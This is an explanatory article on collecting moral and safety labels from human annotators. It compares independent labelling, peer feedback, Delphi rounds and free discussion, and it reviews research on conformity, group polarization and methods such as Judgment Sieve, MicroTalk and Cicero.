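# Group discussion, Delphi rounds and polarization when collecting moral labels

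## What moral labels are and how annotators can influence one another

A moral label is a recorded judgment that an action, a text or an AI model's answer is acceptable, harmful or wrong. Projects pay or recruit people, called annotators, to choose a category or a point on a scale for each item. Annotators often disagree, and some projects let them compare views before the labels are final. Whether this improves the labels depends on what they are for and how the annotators confer.

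Moral labels come in several forms. Annotators for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI models across cultures and languages, view a prompt with its image and mark the model's response Safe, Unsafe or Unsure. They also rate the severity of any violation on a five-point scale and consult written standards in borderline cases. For *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), five annotators judged each action in a pictured scene as morally appropriate, morally inappropriate or physically impossible, and explained their choices in their own words. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) pairs 32,000 real-life anecdotes with 625,000 ethical judgments from community members. Each anecdote has a label distribution, which is the full spread of answers instead of one winning label.

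*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers use safety labels throughout a model's development. Labelled examples serve as training data. Labels also supply the reward signal, a score during training that makes a model more likely to repeat some answers and less likely to repeat others. Evaluators also use labels to test how the model behaves. At each of these stages, most moral labels can be checked only against people's judgments, whereas a chess puzzle has a solution and a forecast eventually proves true or false. This limits how far research that scores groups against known answers applies to moral labelling.

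### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement arises because annotators misunderstand the instructions or because the policy has a gap. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations from the DICES dataset, each labeled by 123 annotators. Annotators were instructed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and the policy did not settle whether this was good enough.

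Disagreement can also come from values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a reply that suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled it unsafe as possible medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. This difference could as easily reflect what the annotators know about coughs as what they value. Misunderstandings require better training, gaps in the policy require clearer wording, and differences in values require a decision about how to accommodate both views. These categories overlap, since closing a gap in a policy often means choosing between values.

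Disagreement between annotators is different from ambiguity, which is one annotator's uncertainty about an item, often because context is missing. Two annotators can each be certain and still give opposite labels.

Values also vary by place. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched more than a thousand candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of their annotators. In six of the eight, an annotator's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar values, such as Latin America) helped predict the ratings even after the model accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They then sorted countries into four broader cultural groups and looked for items that exactly one group would probably call unsafe. In most of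 the datasets they could check, roughly 10 percent of items met that test, but only about 3 percent did under a stricter threshold.

One of those items is a comment that opens with "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All five annotators from traditional countries that prize self-expression found it harmful, while none of the eight from secular countries that prize self-expression did. Thirteen people is a small sample, so Saakyan and colleagues start by treating every possible rate of "harmful" votes in a group as equally likely, then update on the votes. With five votes out of five, the probability that most of the traditional group would call the comment harmful is 1 − 0.5⁶, about 0.98. With none out of eight, the probability for the secular group is 0.5⁹, about 0.002. The split is therefore unlikely to be due to chance if the annotators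 are typical of their groups, but people who sign up for labelling work may not be.

Hiring experts does not eliminate disagreement between annotators. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to the different frameworks and norms they applied.

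Research on moral judgment often contrasts utilitarian and deontological judgments, which come from different moral frameworks. In the utilitarian framework, whether an action is right depends on its consequences for everyone affected, so it is right to push one man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In the deontological framework, some duties and rights bind whatever the consequences, so the push is wrong even though four more people would live.

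### What a label is meant to record

A project might label the comment about the Church to record the correct application of a written policy, the spread of opinion in some population, or a considered verdict, meaning what people conclude after hearing one another's reasons. The same discussion among annotators affects each of these differently.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call policy labels prescriptive and opinion labels descriptive. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Annotators who reported whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached 0.20, and those who applied detailed guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, who were given a short definition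 of hate speech and asked whether each post met it, reached 0.15. People seem to fall back on their own views when they lack detailed guidance, so better guidelines are a serious alternative to discussion for policy labels.

The wording of the question also affects the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some annotators whether forum comments and photographs had certain features, and asked others whether they broke a rule against those features. Annotators who were asked about the rule found fewer violations than the other group's answers implied. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 for photographs of meals and dogs. A project that needs labels for policy violations should therefore show its annotators the policy, whether or not they will confer.

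Suppose the policy bans attacks on believers but permits criticism of religious institutions. An annotator who marked the comment about the Church harmful may have missed the second clause, which a colleague can point out. Discussion helps here because annotators can check their labels against a written policy. It may also reveal a gap in the policy, such as how to decide whether "Disgusting!" is aimed at the institution or its members. The project should then revise the policy to close the gap, since annotators elsewhere will not have heard the discussion.

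If the project wants to know how people see the comment, the same conversation can make the labels misleading. Before the annotators talk, none of the eight in one group and all five in the other label the comment harmful. If the five listen to the others and give way, all thirteen annotators are recorded as finding it harmless, and anyone who reads the record as a survey will infer a consensus that doesn't exist outside that group. The thirteen labels are also no longer independent, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

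A considered verdict, by contrast, exists only after people have conferred. The closest familiar example is a jury's verdict, and Balagopalan and colleagues mention required unanimity as one way legal systems settle contested findings. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) use the term "deliberative annotation" for structured discussion and the sharing of reasons. They cite work in conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71 percent, and claim that only deliberation among local experts could resolve it. One case can't support such a strong conclusion, but it does show why a project might want a verdict, since local experts know things about a phrase that a vote alone leaves out. The quality of a verdict depends on the discussion that produced it. The psychologist Solomon Asch wrote in 1955, in a passage reprinted in a Macmillan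 textbook, that productive consensus "requires that each individual contribute independently out of his experience and insight".

The purpose of the labels also determines which annotators look out of line. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) compared annotators' harm ratings of AI-generated images with both the collective judgment of the rest of the crowd and labels from experts who followed written guidelines. Groups of Black annotators matched the rest of the crowd least well. They did not come last when compared with the experts, and groups of Latinx and East Asian annotators were the weakest at ordering finer degrees of severity by that standard. An annotator whom colleagues would press to reconsider when the labels serve one purpose may therefore need no correction when they serve another.

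### Four ways of collecting the label

Projects can arrange contact among annotators in many ways, but four arrangements cover most of the ground.

| Arrangement | What annotators see before their last label | The comment about the Church |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | The item and the instructions | Thirteen people label it alone |
| Peer feedback | How others labelled the item, with or without their reasons | Each learns that eight found it harmless and five harmful, and may revise |
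| Delphi | A facilitator's summary of anonymous answers, over repeated rounds | The facilitator reports the split and the reasons on each side without names, and everyone answers again |
| Free discussion | Whatever other members choose to tell them | The thirteen talk directly, with no fixed rounds and no control over who says what |

Each arrangement can produce more than one kind of label. An annotator gives the first private label alone, before learning others' views. The same annotator gives the final private label alone, after feedback or discussion. The group label is the single answer that the group agrees on or votes for. If a project keeps only the group label, researchers cannot later determine which annotators changed their answers.

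Agreement means something different once people have seen one another's answers. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people solve chess puzzles together, twelve candidate annotators classified 34 remarks each and matched the reference labels 65.4 percent of the time on average. After they had seen the reference and revised their answers, the average was 92.3 percent. The paper warns that the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference and must not be used as a measure of independent reliability. This warning applies at least as strongly to moral labels, where the reference is itself somebody's judgment.

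### Why a label changes

An annotator who changes a label from "harmless" to "harmful" after hearing from colleagues may have learned something, or may want to avoid a quarrel. Psychologists have distinguished these two kinds of influence since 1955, when Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* criticized most researchers for grouping all kinds of "group" influence together. Informational influence means changing a label because one takes others' views or reasons as evidence. Normative influence means changing it to fit in or avoid disapproval, without being persuaded. According to BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming*, a psychology textbook, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion.

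A final private label helps distinguish normative influence from persuasion. If an annotator goes along with a group label of "harmful" but marks the comment harmless again when alone, normative influence is the more likely explanation. If the annotator keeps the new label in private, persuasion is more plausible, though some people will also stick to a position just because they have taken it publicly.

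In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved, though the movement was an illusion. The encyclopedia article *Social Influence* describes how people who watched in groups gradually converged on a shared estimate and kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. Annotators assigning moral labels cannot look up the answer either. But they already have convictions about subjects such as religion or violence, while Sherif's participants had none about the light, so moral labels should be harder to influence.

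Annotators who work alone can still face social pressure. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators often try to judge unclear items from the standpoint of whoever commissioned the work. They have reason to do so, since 94 percent of online pieceworkers in one survey the paper cites had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it. Munir and colleagues describe a related effect, in which annotators who see a plausible suggestion from a model tend to confirm it. A first private label is therefore independent of the other annotators, but not necessarily of these other influences.

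### Agreeing more and moving further out

Three annotators rate a comment on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful), with a midpoint of 5. Their first private labels are 6, 7 and 8. After they discuss the comment, their final private labels are 8, 8 and 9.

The mean has risen from 7 to 8.33, so the group is more extreme after the discussion. The sample standard deviation measures the spread of the ratings. It is calculated by squaring each rating's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of ratings minus one, and taking the square root. It is √((1 + 0 + 1)/2) = 1.0 before the discussion and √((0.11 + 0.11 + 0.44)/2), or about 0.58, afterwards, so the group also agrees more.

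Convergence means that the labels within a group become less spread out. Group polarization means that, after discussion, the group's average moves further in the direction it already leaned. Depolarization means that the average moves towards the midpoint. The spread and the average can change separately, as other possible outcomes for the same three people show.

| Ratings after starting at 6, 7, 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Change |
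|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | 0 | Convergence only |
| 7, 8, 9 | 8.00 | 1.0 | Group polarization only |
| 8, 8, 9 | 8.33 | 0.58 | Convergence and group polarization |
| 5, 5, 6 | 5.33 | 0.58 | Convergence and depolarization |

In psychology, "polarization" describes one group moving together, rather than two camps drifting apart as in everyday speech. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, writes that members of a deliberating group usually end up at a more extreme position in the direction of their earlier inclinations, and Chicago Booth's *Polarization* counts hundreds of such findings from more than a dozen countries. According to EBSCO, groups that lean towards risk become riskier and groups that lean towards caution become more cautious. The 9 in the example is also realistic, since Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* notes that groups sometimes end up more extreme than any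 member's initial rating.

The ratings alone don't show whether 8.33 is a better label than 7. One annotator may have recognized a coded threat that the other two had missed, in which case the higher ratings are an improvement, or the three may simply have encouraged one another to rate higher. There is no answer key, so one has to look at the reasons they exchanged.

The effect of the shift depends on how the project turns ratings into categories. If everything above 5 counts as harmful, the vote is unanimous before and after the discussion, so the shift doesn't change the label. If 8 is the threshold for "severe", one of the three annotators reached it before the discussion and all three did after.

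Discussion can distort comparisons between groups even more. Suppose a second panel, from another region, starts at 2, 3 and 4 and moves by the same amounts in the other direction, to 1, 2 and 2. The gap between the two panels' means grows from 4 points to 6.67, while the members of each panel agree more with one another. A project that let annotators confer within their own region and then compared regions would report a larger cultural difference than the first private labels showed.

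## Choosing which disagreements to discuss

Every annotator should first label every item privately, because otherwise the project can't tell which items are in dispute. These labels also show where discussion would be a waste, which matters because discussion is expensive. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) paid annotators up to $7 to rate ten online comments alone, and paid discussants $20 for an hour that included ten discussions.

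Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the item lacks context, because the instructions define a category vaguely, or because they hold different values. Discussion helps with some of these causes much more than others, so disagreement alone is not a sufficient reason to hold one.

### Causes and remedies

Slips are the simplest case. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on toxic comments, lists misclicks and carelessness among the causes of disagreement, and notes that one person may label a borderline comment differently the second time. Some annotators scan for swear words, and others miss the one abusive sentence in a long post. Someone who marked the comment about the Catholic Church harmful after reading only "Disgusting!" needs to reread it, which doesn't require a group discussion.

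In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators rechecked their disagreements and sorted them into errors, compatible answers and subjective differences. At first they had chosen exactly the same answers on between 34 and 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected the errors, and with compatible answers counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 percent of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Annotators may have called some differences errors in deference to the colleague whose answer they were reviewing, so it is safer to ask them to recheck their own labels before showing them anyone else's.

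When context is missing, the group needs information that none of its members has. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where annotators must know who wrote the post to judge whether it is hate speech. Annotators who don't know can still agree on a guess, but the label will then look more settled than it is. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, recommends reprocessing the data or filtering out such items. For a forum comment, reprocessing might mean retrieving the post it answered.

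Discussion helps most when a definition is vague. Oesterling and colleagues describe a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether people may quote such language to educate others. Two annotators who compare reasons will soon find that they read the ban differently. The project team can then add the missing clause to the instructions.

Differences of value may be the most common cause of disagreement over moral labels. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues found in 2023 that subjectivity was the dominant source of disagreement about offensive language. For such disagreements, *Data Annotation as Measurement* recommends better instructions or revised categories, the same remedies it gives for unclear instructions, while Zhang and colleagues argue that projects should capture differences of opinion. The choice depends on what the labels are meant to record.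 A company can write its own answer into its policy, and a survey of opinion should keep the distribution of labels. If the labels are meant to record a considered verdict, annotators should discuss the disagreement, even though they may still disagree afterwards.

It is often hard to tell which cause is behind a disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest a rough test, which is to give annotators more information or time. Unintended disagreement should then shrink, while differences of opinion stay constant. Patterns across many labels also help. Oesterling and colleagues trained a simple model of each annotator's implicit rules and compared it with a model trained on expert labels. Some annotators consistently marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. This pattern is too regular to be a slip, and the policy didn't say how to handle such questions.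 As Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, the models show what annotators disagree about but not why, so somebody still has to ask the annotators.

### Asking for a range instead of a point

An annotator who puts a comment in the middle of a toxicity scale may be sure that it is moderately toxic, or may have no idea how toxic it is. A single rating looks the same in both cases. In *Goldilocks*, Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) therefore ask annotators for a range. Their scale shows example comments that people have already rated. The annotator moves one marker up from the bottom and stops at the first example they can't confidently call less toxic than the new comment. They then move a second marker down from the top and stop at the first example they can't confidently call more toxic. The annotator would accept any rating between the two markers.

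The width of these ranges measures something different from the spread of ordinary ratings. Chen and colleagues compared the two for toxicity and for judgments of how filling a pictured meal was, and found almost no correlation (R² below 0.01). A project that treats widely scattered ratings as a sign that an item is unclear will therefore often be wrong.

Ranges take longer to collect than single ratings. The median annotator needed about ten minutes, including training, to place ten comments with ranges, and about four minutes with single ratings. The example comments are useful even without ranges. Annotators who rated toxicity against seven examples disagreed about 13 percent less than those whose scale had only verbal descriptions, so examples are worth trying before any discussion. But examples increased disagreement when people guessed ages from photographs, probably because everyone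 already understands a scale in years.

### The Judgment Sieve workflow

Chen and Zhang use the ranges to decide what each item needs. Their workflow has five steps.

1. Annotators give their ranges alone.
2. The project calculates an ambiguity score and a disagreement score for each item.
3. If the ambiguity score is above a set threshold, the project looks for more context. If the disagreement score is above its own threshold, a new group rates the item, discusses its differences and proposes a general guideline for similar cases.
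4. The project adds the context to the item and the guidelines to the instructions.
5. Annotators label again, and the project repeats the process until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

Suppose that annotator *i*'s range on a 0 to 1 scale runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, and that there are *n* annotators. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges:

Ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

The disagreement score starts from the share of one annotator's range that another annotator's range covers:

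Overlap(i, j) = max(min(uᵢ, uⱼ) − max(lᵢ, lⱼ), 0) / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Wide ranges overlap easily by chance. A range that takes up half the scale, dropped at random, will cover about half of any other range. Chen and Zhang therefore subtract the width of *j*'s range as the overlap expected by chance. They add up the differences over all the other annotators, average the totals and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement:

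Disagreement = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Overlap(i, j) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

A score of 0 means the ranges overlap about as much as random ones would. The total grows with the number of annotators, so scores are comparable only between items rated by the same number of people.

Suppose one annotator gives a comment the range 0.1 to 0.3 and another gives it 0.6 to 0.8. Each range is 0.2 wide, so ambiguity is 0.2. The ranges don't overlap, so each annotator's agreement with the other is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and disagreement is 0.2. This comment is worth discussing because both annotators have fairly definite views, and those views differ.

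On another comment, the two annotators give ranges of 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.8. Ambiguity is now 0.5. The ranges overlap from 0.3 to 0.7, a length of 0.4, or 0.8 of each range. Agreement is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and disagreement is −0.3. The ranges overlap more than chance would predict, but neither annotator can tell whether the comment is mild or severe without more context.

When two annotators' ranges don't overlap, the disagreement score is the average width of the ranges, however far apart they are. Two annotators who answer 0.05 to 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.95 are both nearly certain and disagree almost completely, yet their score is only 0.05, a quarter of the score in the first example. People with firm moral convictions are likely to give narrow ranges, so the score could rank some of the sharpest disputes below milder ones. A project can guard against this by also checking the distance between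 the midpoints of the ranges.

The score also can't show whether a disagreement comes from a vague definition, a difference of values or a misclick, since any of these can put annotators' ranges in different places. Somebody has to read the item and the annotators' reasons before calling a meeting.

Many safety labels are categories, so annotators can't answer with a range. Chen and Zhang suggest letting each annotator divide probability among the categories instead, such as 60 percent "harmful" and 40 percent "harmless". The spread within one annotator's answer would measure ambiguity, and the distance between annotators' answers would measure disagreement. They did not test this version.

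### What the experiment found

To test the method, Chen and Zhang had annotators rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. Each task had three separate sets of 25 annotators, and each annotator rated ten items. One set saw only the items. Another also saw context, either a sentence using each word or the comment that came before. The third set had extra guidelines in its instructions.

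Forty other people produced the guidelines. They met in groups of two or three in a text chat, where they could see one another's ranges, and nobody could leave until their group had proposed a guideline. Chen and Zhang removed near-duplicates, which left six guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity.

| Change from the items-only ratings | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity of the most ambiguous tenth, with context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
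| Disagreement on the most disputed tenth, with guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement on all items, with context | +2.06% (not significant) | +3.54% (not significant) |

The falls of 22.2 and 11.2 percent come from comparing annotators who read the guidelines with annotators who didn't. None of these annotators took part in the discussions or saw a colleague's rating, so pressure to conform can't explain the result. The figures don't include the discussants' own labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether discussion made the discussants agree more with each other.

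The gain for toxicity was half the gain for word similarity, and toxicity is much closer to a moral label. Chen and Zhang suspect that people find disagreements about toxicity harder to resolve. Some of the guidelines were also of little help. For example, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic" leaves each annotator to decide what counts as condescending.

A tenth of 50 items is five, so these results are based on very few word pairs and comments. High disagreement scores also tend to fall when new annotators rate the same items, because the first scores were partly high by chance. Context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, which suggests that chance wasn't the whole explanation. Having a new group rate those items without help would have been a better check.

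When Chen and Zhang applied each remedy to every item, context reduced ambiguity but slightly raised disagreement, and guidelines had no significant effect on either score. The rise could be noise, since it missed the strict 0.01 significance level they had chosen in advance (p = 0.026 for toxicity). If it is real, the rough test that Zhang and colleagues suggest is less reliable than it sounds. Annotators who were unsure about a comment may have learned enough from the context to form opposing views.

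To see what targeting would achieve, Chen and Zhang simulated it on the ratings they already had. They gave the most ambiguous tenth of items the ratings made with context, and the most disputed tenth the ratings made with guidelines. Items that fell into both groups got the ratings made with context, because a 2018 study of crowd work had found that discussion can fail when context is missing. All other items kept their original ratings. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks. The largest drops were 8.7 percent for disagreement on word similarity and 6.4 percent for ambiguity on toxicity. None of the overall changes was statistically significant, which is unsurprising when at least four fifths of the items stayed the same. Targeting is still a promising idea, but it has little direct evidence behind it.

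Lower scores don't necessarily mean better labels, either. Annotators became less certain about how similar "bank" and "money" are after they read a sentence about the bank of a river. Chen and Zhang consider this an improvement because the pair is ambiguous. The guidelines also made annotators less certain about the most disputed word pairs, perhaps by giving them more to consider. Someone who hesitates over a moral label after learning more about a comment may likewise be judging it better than before.

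### Using the guidelines

A written guideline is a useful product of discussion because people can inspect it, whereas a group label alone doesn't show the reasons behind it. The project can then accept, amend or reject the guideline. Another of the toxicity guidelines, for example, is "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic".

The rule may still contain a value judgment that two or three discussants made on everyone's behalf, so whoever is responsible for the policy should approve it before it is added to the instructions. If the labels are meant to record annotators' opinions, the rule should be left out of the instructions, because it would push annotators toward the discussants' judgment.

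A new guideline also affects items that nobody discussed. If annotators relabel only the disputed items, the dataset ends up with two standards, one for labels made before the guideline and one for labels made after. The project should find the earlier items that the guideline covers and have annotators relabel them. Chen and Zhang point out that long instructions also cause problems, because annotators struggle to find or understand the rule they need.

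A project that discusses only disputed items will miss errors that all its annotators share. The five annotators from traditional countries all gave the comment about the Church the same label, and the eight from secular countries all gave it the opposite one, so a panel drawn from only one of these groups would never discuss it. Recruiting a more varied panel is the best protection. It also makes sense to add a small random sample of undisputed items to the discussion list, because annotators who have to justify a unanimous label will sometimes find that they have no reasons for it.

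## What annotators gain from exchanging reasons

An annotator who sees only a colleague's vote can learn that the colleague disagrees, but not why. A reason may include something the annotator can check. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked people who had discussed disputed texts in small groups how they had settled their disagreements. Some said a colleague had pointed out a detail they had overlooked, or an assumption they had made without noticing. Others said the group had worked out what the task required, or had used examples to change a member's mind.

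All of this could happen in a discussion of the comment about the Catholic Church. One annotator may have missed that the comment is aimed at an institution. Another may have assumed the writer posted it under a parishioner's obituary, though nothing in the item suggests this. Two others may read the comment the same way but define "harmful" differently, one counting any insult and the other only attacks on people. And if someone thinks every insult to an organization is harmful, a colleague can offer a counterexample, such as an equally rude comment about a tax office.

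Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. Annotators can settle the missed target and the imagined obituary by rereading the item, and the definition by consulting a written policy, if it covers the case. The counterexample shows that two of a person's judgments conflict, but not which one is wrong. The annotator could decide that the comment about the Church is harmless after all, or that the one about the tax office is harmful too.

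### Reading one opposing argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested how annotators respond to a single argument from someone who disagrees. The annotators read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a certain place. Some of the rules are surprising. Holding national office in a country counts as living there, but working in a place does not. Annotators answered, explained their answer in writing, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer.

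On ten difficult sentences, annotators who went through all these steps were right 71 percent of the time in the end, compared with 59 percent for those who only gave an answer. Annotators who had to justify their answers were already right 66 percent of the time before reading any opposing argument, which accounts for more than half of the gap. Writing down a reason may help by itself, although Drapeau and colleagues can't rule out that different kinds of people stayed with each task. A project that wants independent labels can ask for a reason with every first private label, since this requires no contact among annotators.

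Arguments can also mislead. In an early prototype, almost as many annotators abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. In a later test, annotators changed their answer 20 percent of the time after reading another annotator's argument and 46 percent of the time after reading one that the researchers had written. About the same share of changes led to the right answer in both cases.

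Drapeau and colleagues limited the damage from bad arguments in two ways, neither of which would work well for moral labels. In the main test, they showed annotators the arguments of people who had scored best on the other questions, which requires an answer key. They also singled out annotators whose explanations scored as complex on a readability test, and these annotators reached 78 percent after reconsidering. For moral labels, this filter would probably remove many people with less schooling, who may hold different views, as they did about the chatbot that suggested tea for a cough.

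The complete system reached 84 percent accuracy on 20 sentences, while the best voting method stayed below 65 percent no matter how many annotators it used. Extra votes didn't help because most annotators were wrong about the hardest sentences. This is a good argument for exchanging reasons, since one annotator who knows the rule can correct a mistaken majority. However, all 20 sentences were true examples of someone having lived in the place, so anything that made annotators more likely to answer "yes" would also have raised their scores.

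### Answering back

In a live chat, annotators can question each other and respond to what the other person thinks, which they can't do with a stored argument. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system that pairs two annotators who disagree and lets them argue this way. On similar questions about where people had lived, these discussions raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a single stored argument. The experiment had 38 people in the discussions and 12 in the comparison group. Annotators earned $0.50 per discussion, ten times the payment for reconsidering after a stored argument.

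The system did even better on a word puzzle, where accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. Annotators had to find a word related to at least one positive clue and no negative clues. If the positive clues are "suit" and "tie" and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed", "card" is a better answer than "knot", because a knot is a unit of speed. Someone who chose "knot" can see the mistake once it is pointed out, without having to trust the person who points it out. The researchers wrote each puzzle to have one best answer, so disagreements were easier to settle than disputes over moral labels usually are.

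Annotators also had to learn how to argue. Before meeting a partner in the first task, they practised picking the best justification from a list and got feedback on faults such as misquoting a rule or inferring too much from a sentence. The designers noticed in pilot tests that arguments were more convincing when they cited the guidelines, so they condensed the guidelines into five rules with short names. But an annotator can name a rule without showing that it applies, and in the main experiment, using the names had no clear relation to whether a discussion ended in agreement.

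It is unclear how much annotators learned beyond the answers themselves. When they later worked alone on new questions, those who had joined discussions did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A project therefore shouldn't assume that annotators who have discussed ten comments will label the next hundred more accurately.

*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) addresses the problem that complete guidelines are often too difficult to write, even for concepts that seem simple. Annotators interpret the gaps differently, and screening out "bad" annotators doesn't help. Schaekermann and colleagues describe the proposed solution as spending less effort on guidelines beforehand and analysing the concepts that annotators come up with afterwards. If annotators identify a class of comments that insult religious institutions but not believers, the project team can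 make one decision for the whole class. The annotators don't have to agree on the right label, so they have less reason to pressure one another.

### An experiment that let disputes stand

MicroTalk and Cicero both assume that every dispute has a right answer. Schaekermann and colleagues instead let annotators call a dispute "irresolvable". They recruited 316 people and used two tasks. In the relation task, annotators decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place, using a definition from official guidelines. In the sarcasm task, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no formal definition. The sarcasm task is closer to moral labeling, because people can understand every word of a review and still disagree about whether it is sarcastic.

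The experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart.

1. Annotators labelled ten texts alone, highlighted their evidence and predicted whether other people would agree with them.
2. They joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. Everyone had to explain their label in a text chat.
3. They added at least one more comment. Each then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and said what had caused the disagreement.
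4. They saw one another's final choices and explained why they had changed their label or kept it.

After some people dropped out, Schaekermann and colleagues excluded groups that no longer had two members who disagreed. This left 308 of the original 418 groups, 206 with three members and 102 reduced to two. A dispute counted as resolved only if every member privately chose the same label, other than "irresolvable".

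The discussions changed what annotators thought they were disagreeing about. In the relation task, 49 percent of annotators had expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24 percent blamed it afterwards. Annotators had been instructed not to guess at missing information, so colleagues may have reminded them of this. After discussion, 43 percent of annotators in the sarcasm task and 28 percent in the relation task blamed a fuzzy definition. People may not notice that they are using their own definition until they meet someone who uses another. In the sarcasm task, annotators were also not significantly better than chance at predicting which reviews would divide people.

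### Which disputes the groups resolved

Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute when more of their members attributed it to subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Schaekermann and colleagues estimated these effects with logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The coefficient for subjectivity was −2.16, so the odds of resolving a dispute are multiplied by e^(−2.16), or about 0.12, when all members attribute it to subjectivity rather than none.

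If a group of three has an even chance of resolving a dispute that no member calls subjective, the chance drops to about 33 percent when one member calls it subjective and to about 10 percent when all three do. The same calculation gives about 19 percent when all three attribute the dispute to fuzzy definitions, or all three to contradictory evidence.

The annotators named these causes after arguing, just after they chose their final labels. Someone who has failed to persuade two colleagues may well conclude that the question was subjective. The failure may therefore have led to the explanation, so a project can't use these figures to predict which disputes are worth discussing. Disputes in the sarcasm task were also not significantly harder to resolve than those in the relation task, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction.

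The advice to discuss items when a definition is vague is consistent with the result for fuzzy definitions, because the advice depends on the project team adding the missing clause. Until the team does so, annotators can discover that they are using two definitions but have no grounds for choosing between them. In the relation task, some annotators said the written definition had settled the matter, while others saw the lack of instructions on sarcasm as an obstacle.

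These estimates also come from few texts. To find out what makes disputes resolvable, Schaekermann and colleagues focused on the ten most ambiguous texts in each task and had up to 16 groups discuss each one. The regression has no term for the individual text, so a few unusual reviews could have strongly influenced the results.

### Did discussion make the labels more accurate?

In the relation task, 25 sentences had official answers. Annotators scored significantly higher on these after discussion than before. They also scored higher than 26 people who reconsidered after seeing how others had voted, and 24 people who reconsidered with no new information. Neither group's scores differed detectably from those of the annotators' initial labels. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the discussion, not from a second look or from learning that others disagreed.

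The evidence that discussion helps is stronger than the evidence that seeing votes does not. Discussion beat the display of votes in a direct comparison, but only 26 people were in the group that saw votes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing them. Also, although 316 people were recruited, the reported statistics imply that the accuracy test used only 119 individual scores across all conditions.

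Two features of the design may have made discussion look more effective than it was. Only the discussants had to explain their labels in writing, and the MicroTalk experiment suggests that writing a reason may help even if nobody answers it. The scoring also left out every answer that an annotator had changed to "irresolvable". An annotator who got six of ten sentences right and then marked two of the wrong ones irresolvable would go from 60 percent to 75 percent (six of eight) without correcting any labels.

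Money may have encouraged agreement too. Annotators earned $1 for each stage, and the researchers offered another $0.50 for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer, which could be "irresolvable". Few texts had an official answer, so the researchers paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels. Because the offer required the whole group to be right, a member with doubts had some reason to go along with the others. Private final labels don't remove this incentive, because people can tell from the chat which label the group favors.

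Schaekermann and colleagues also claim that their workflow discouraged groupthink, meaning blindly following the majority. For groups that started out split two to one, they compared how often the group adopted the majority's label with how often it did not. The difference was not significant (p = 0.44), and they took this as evidence that the majority had no special influence.

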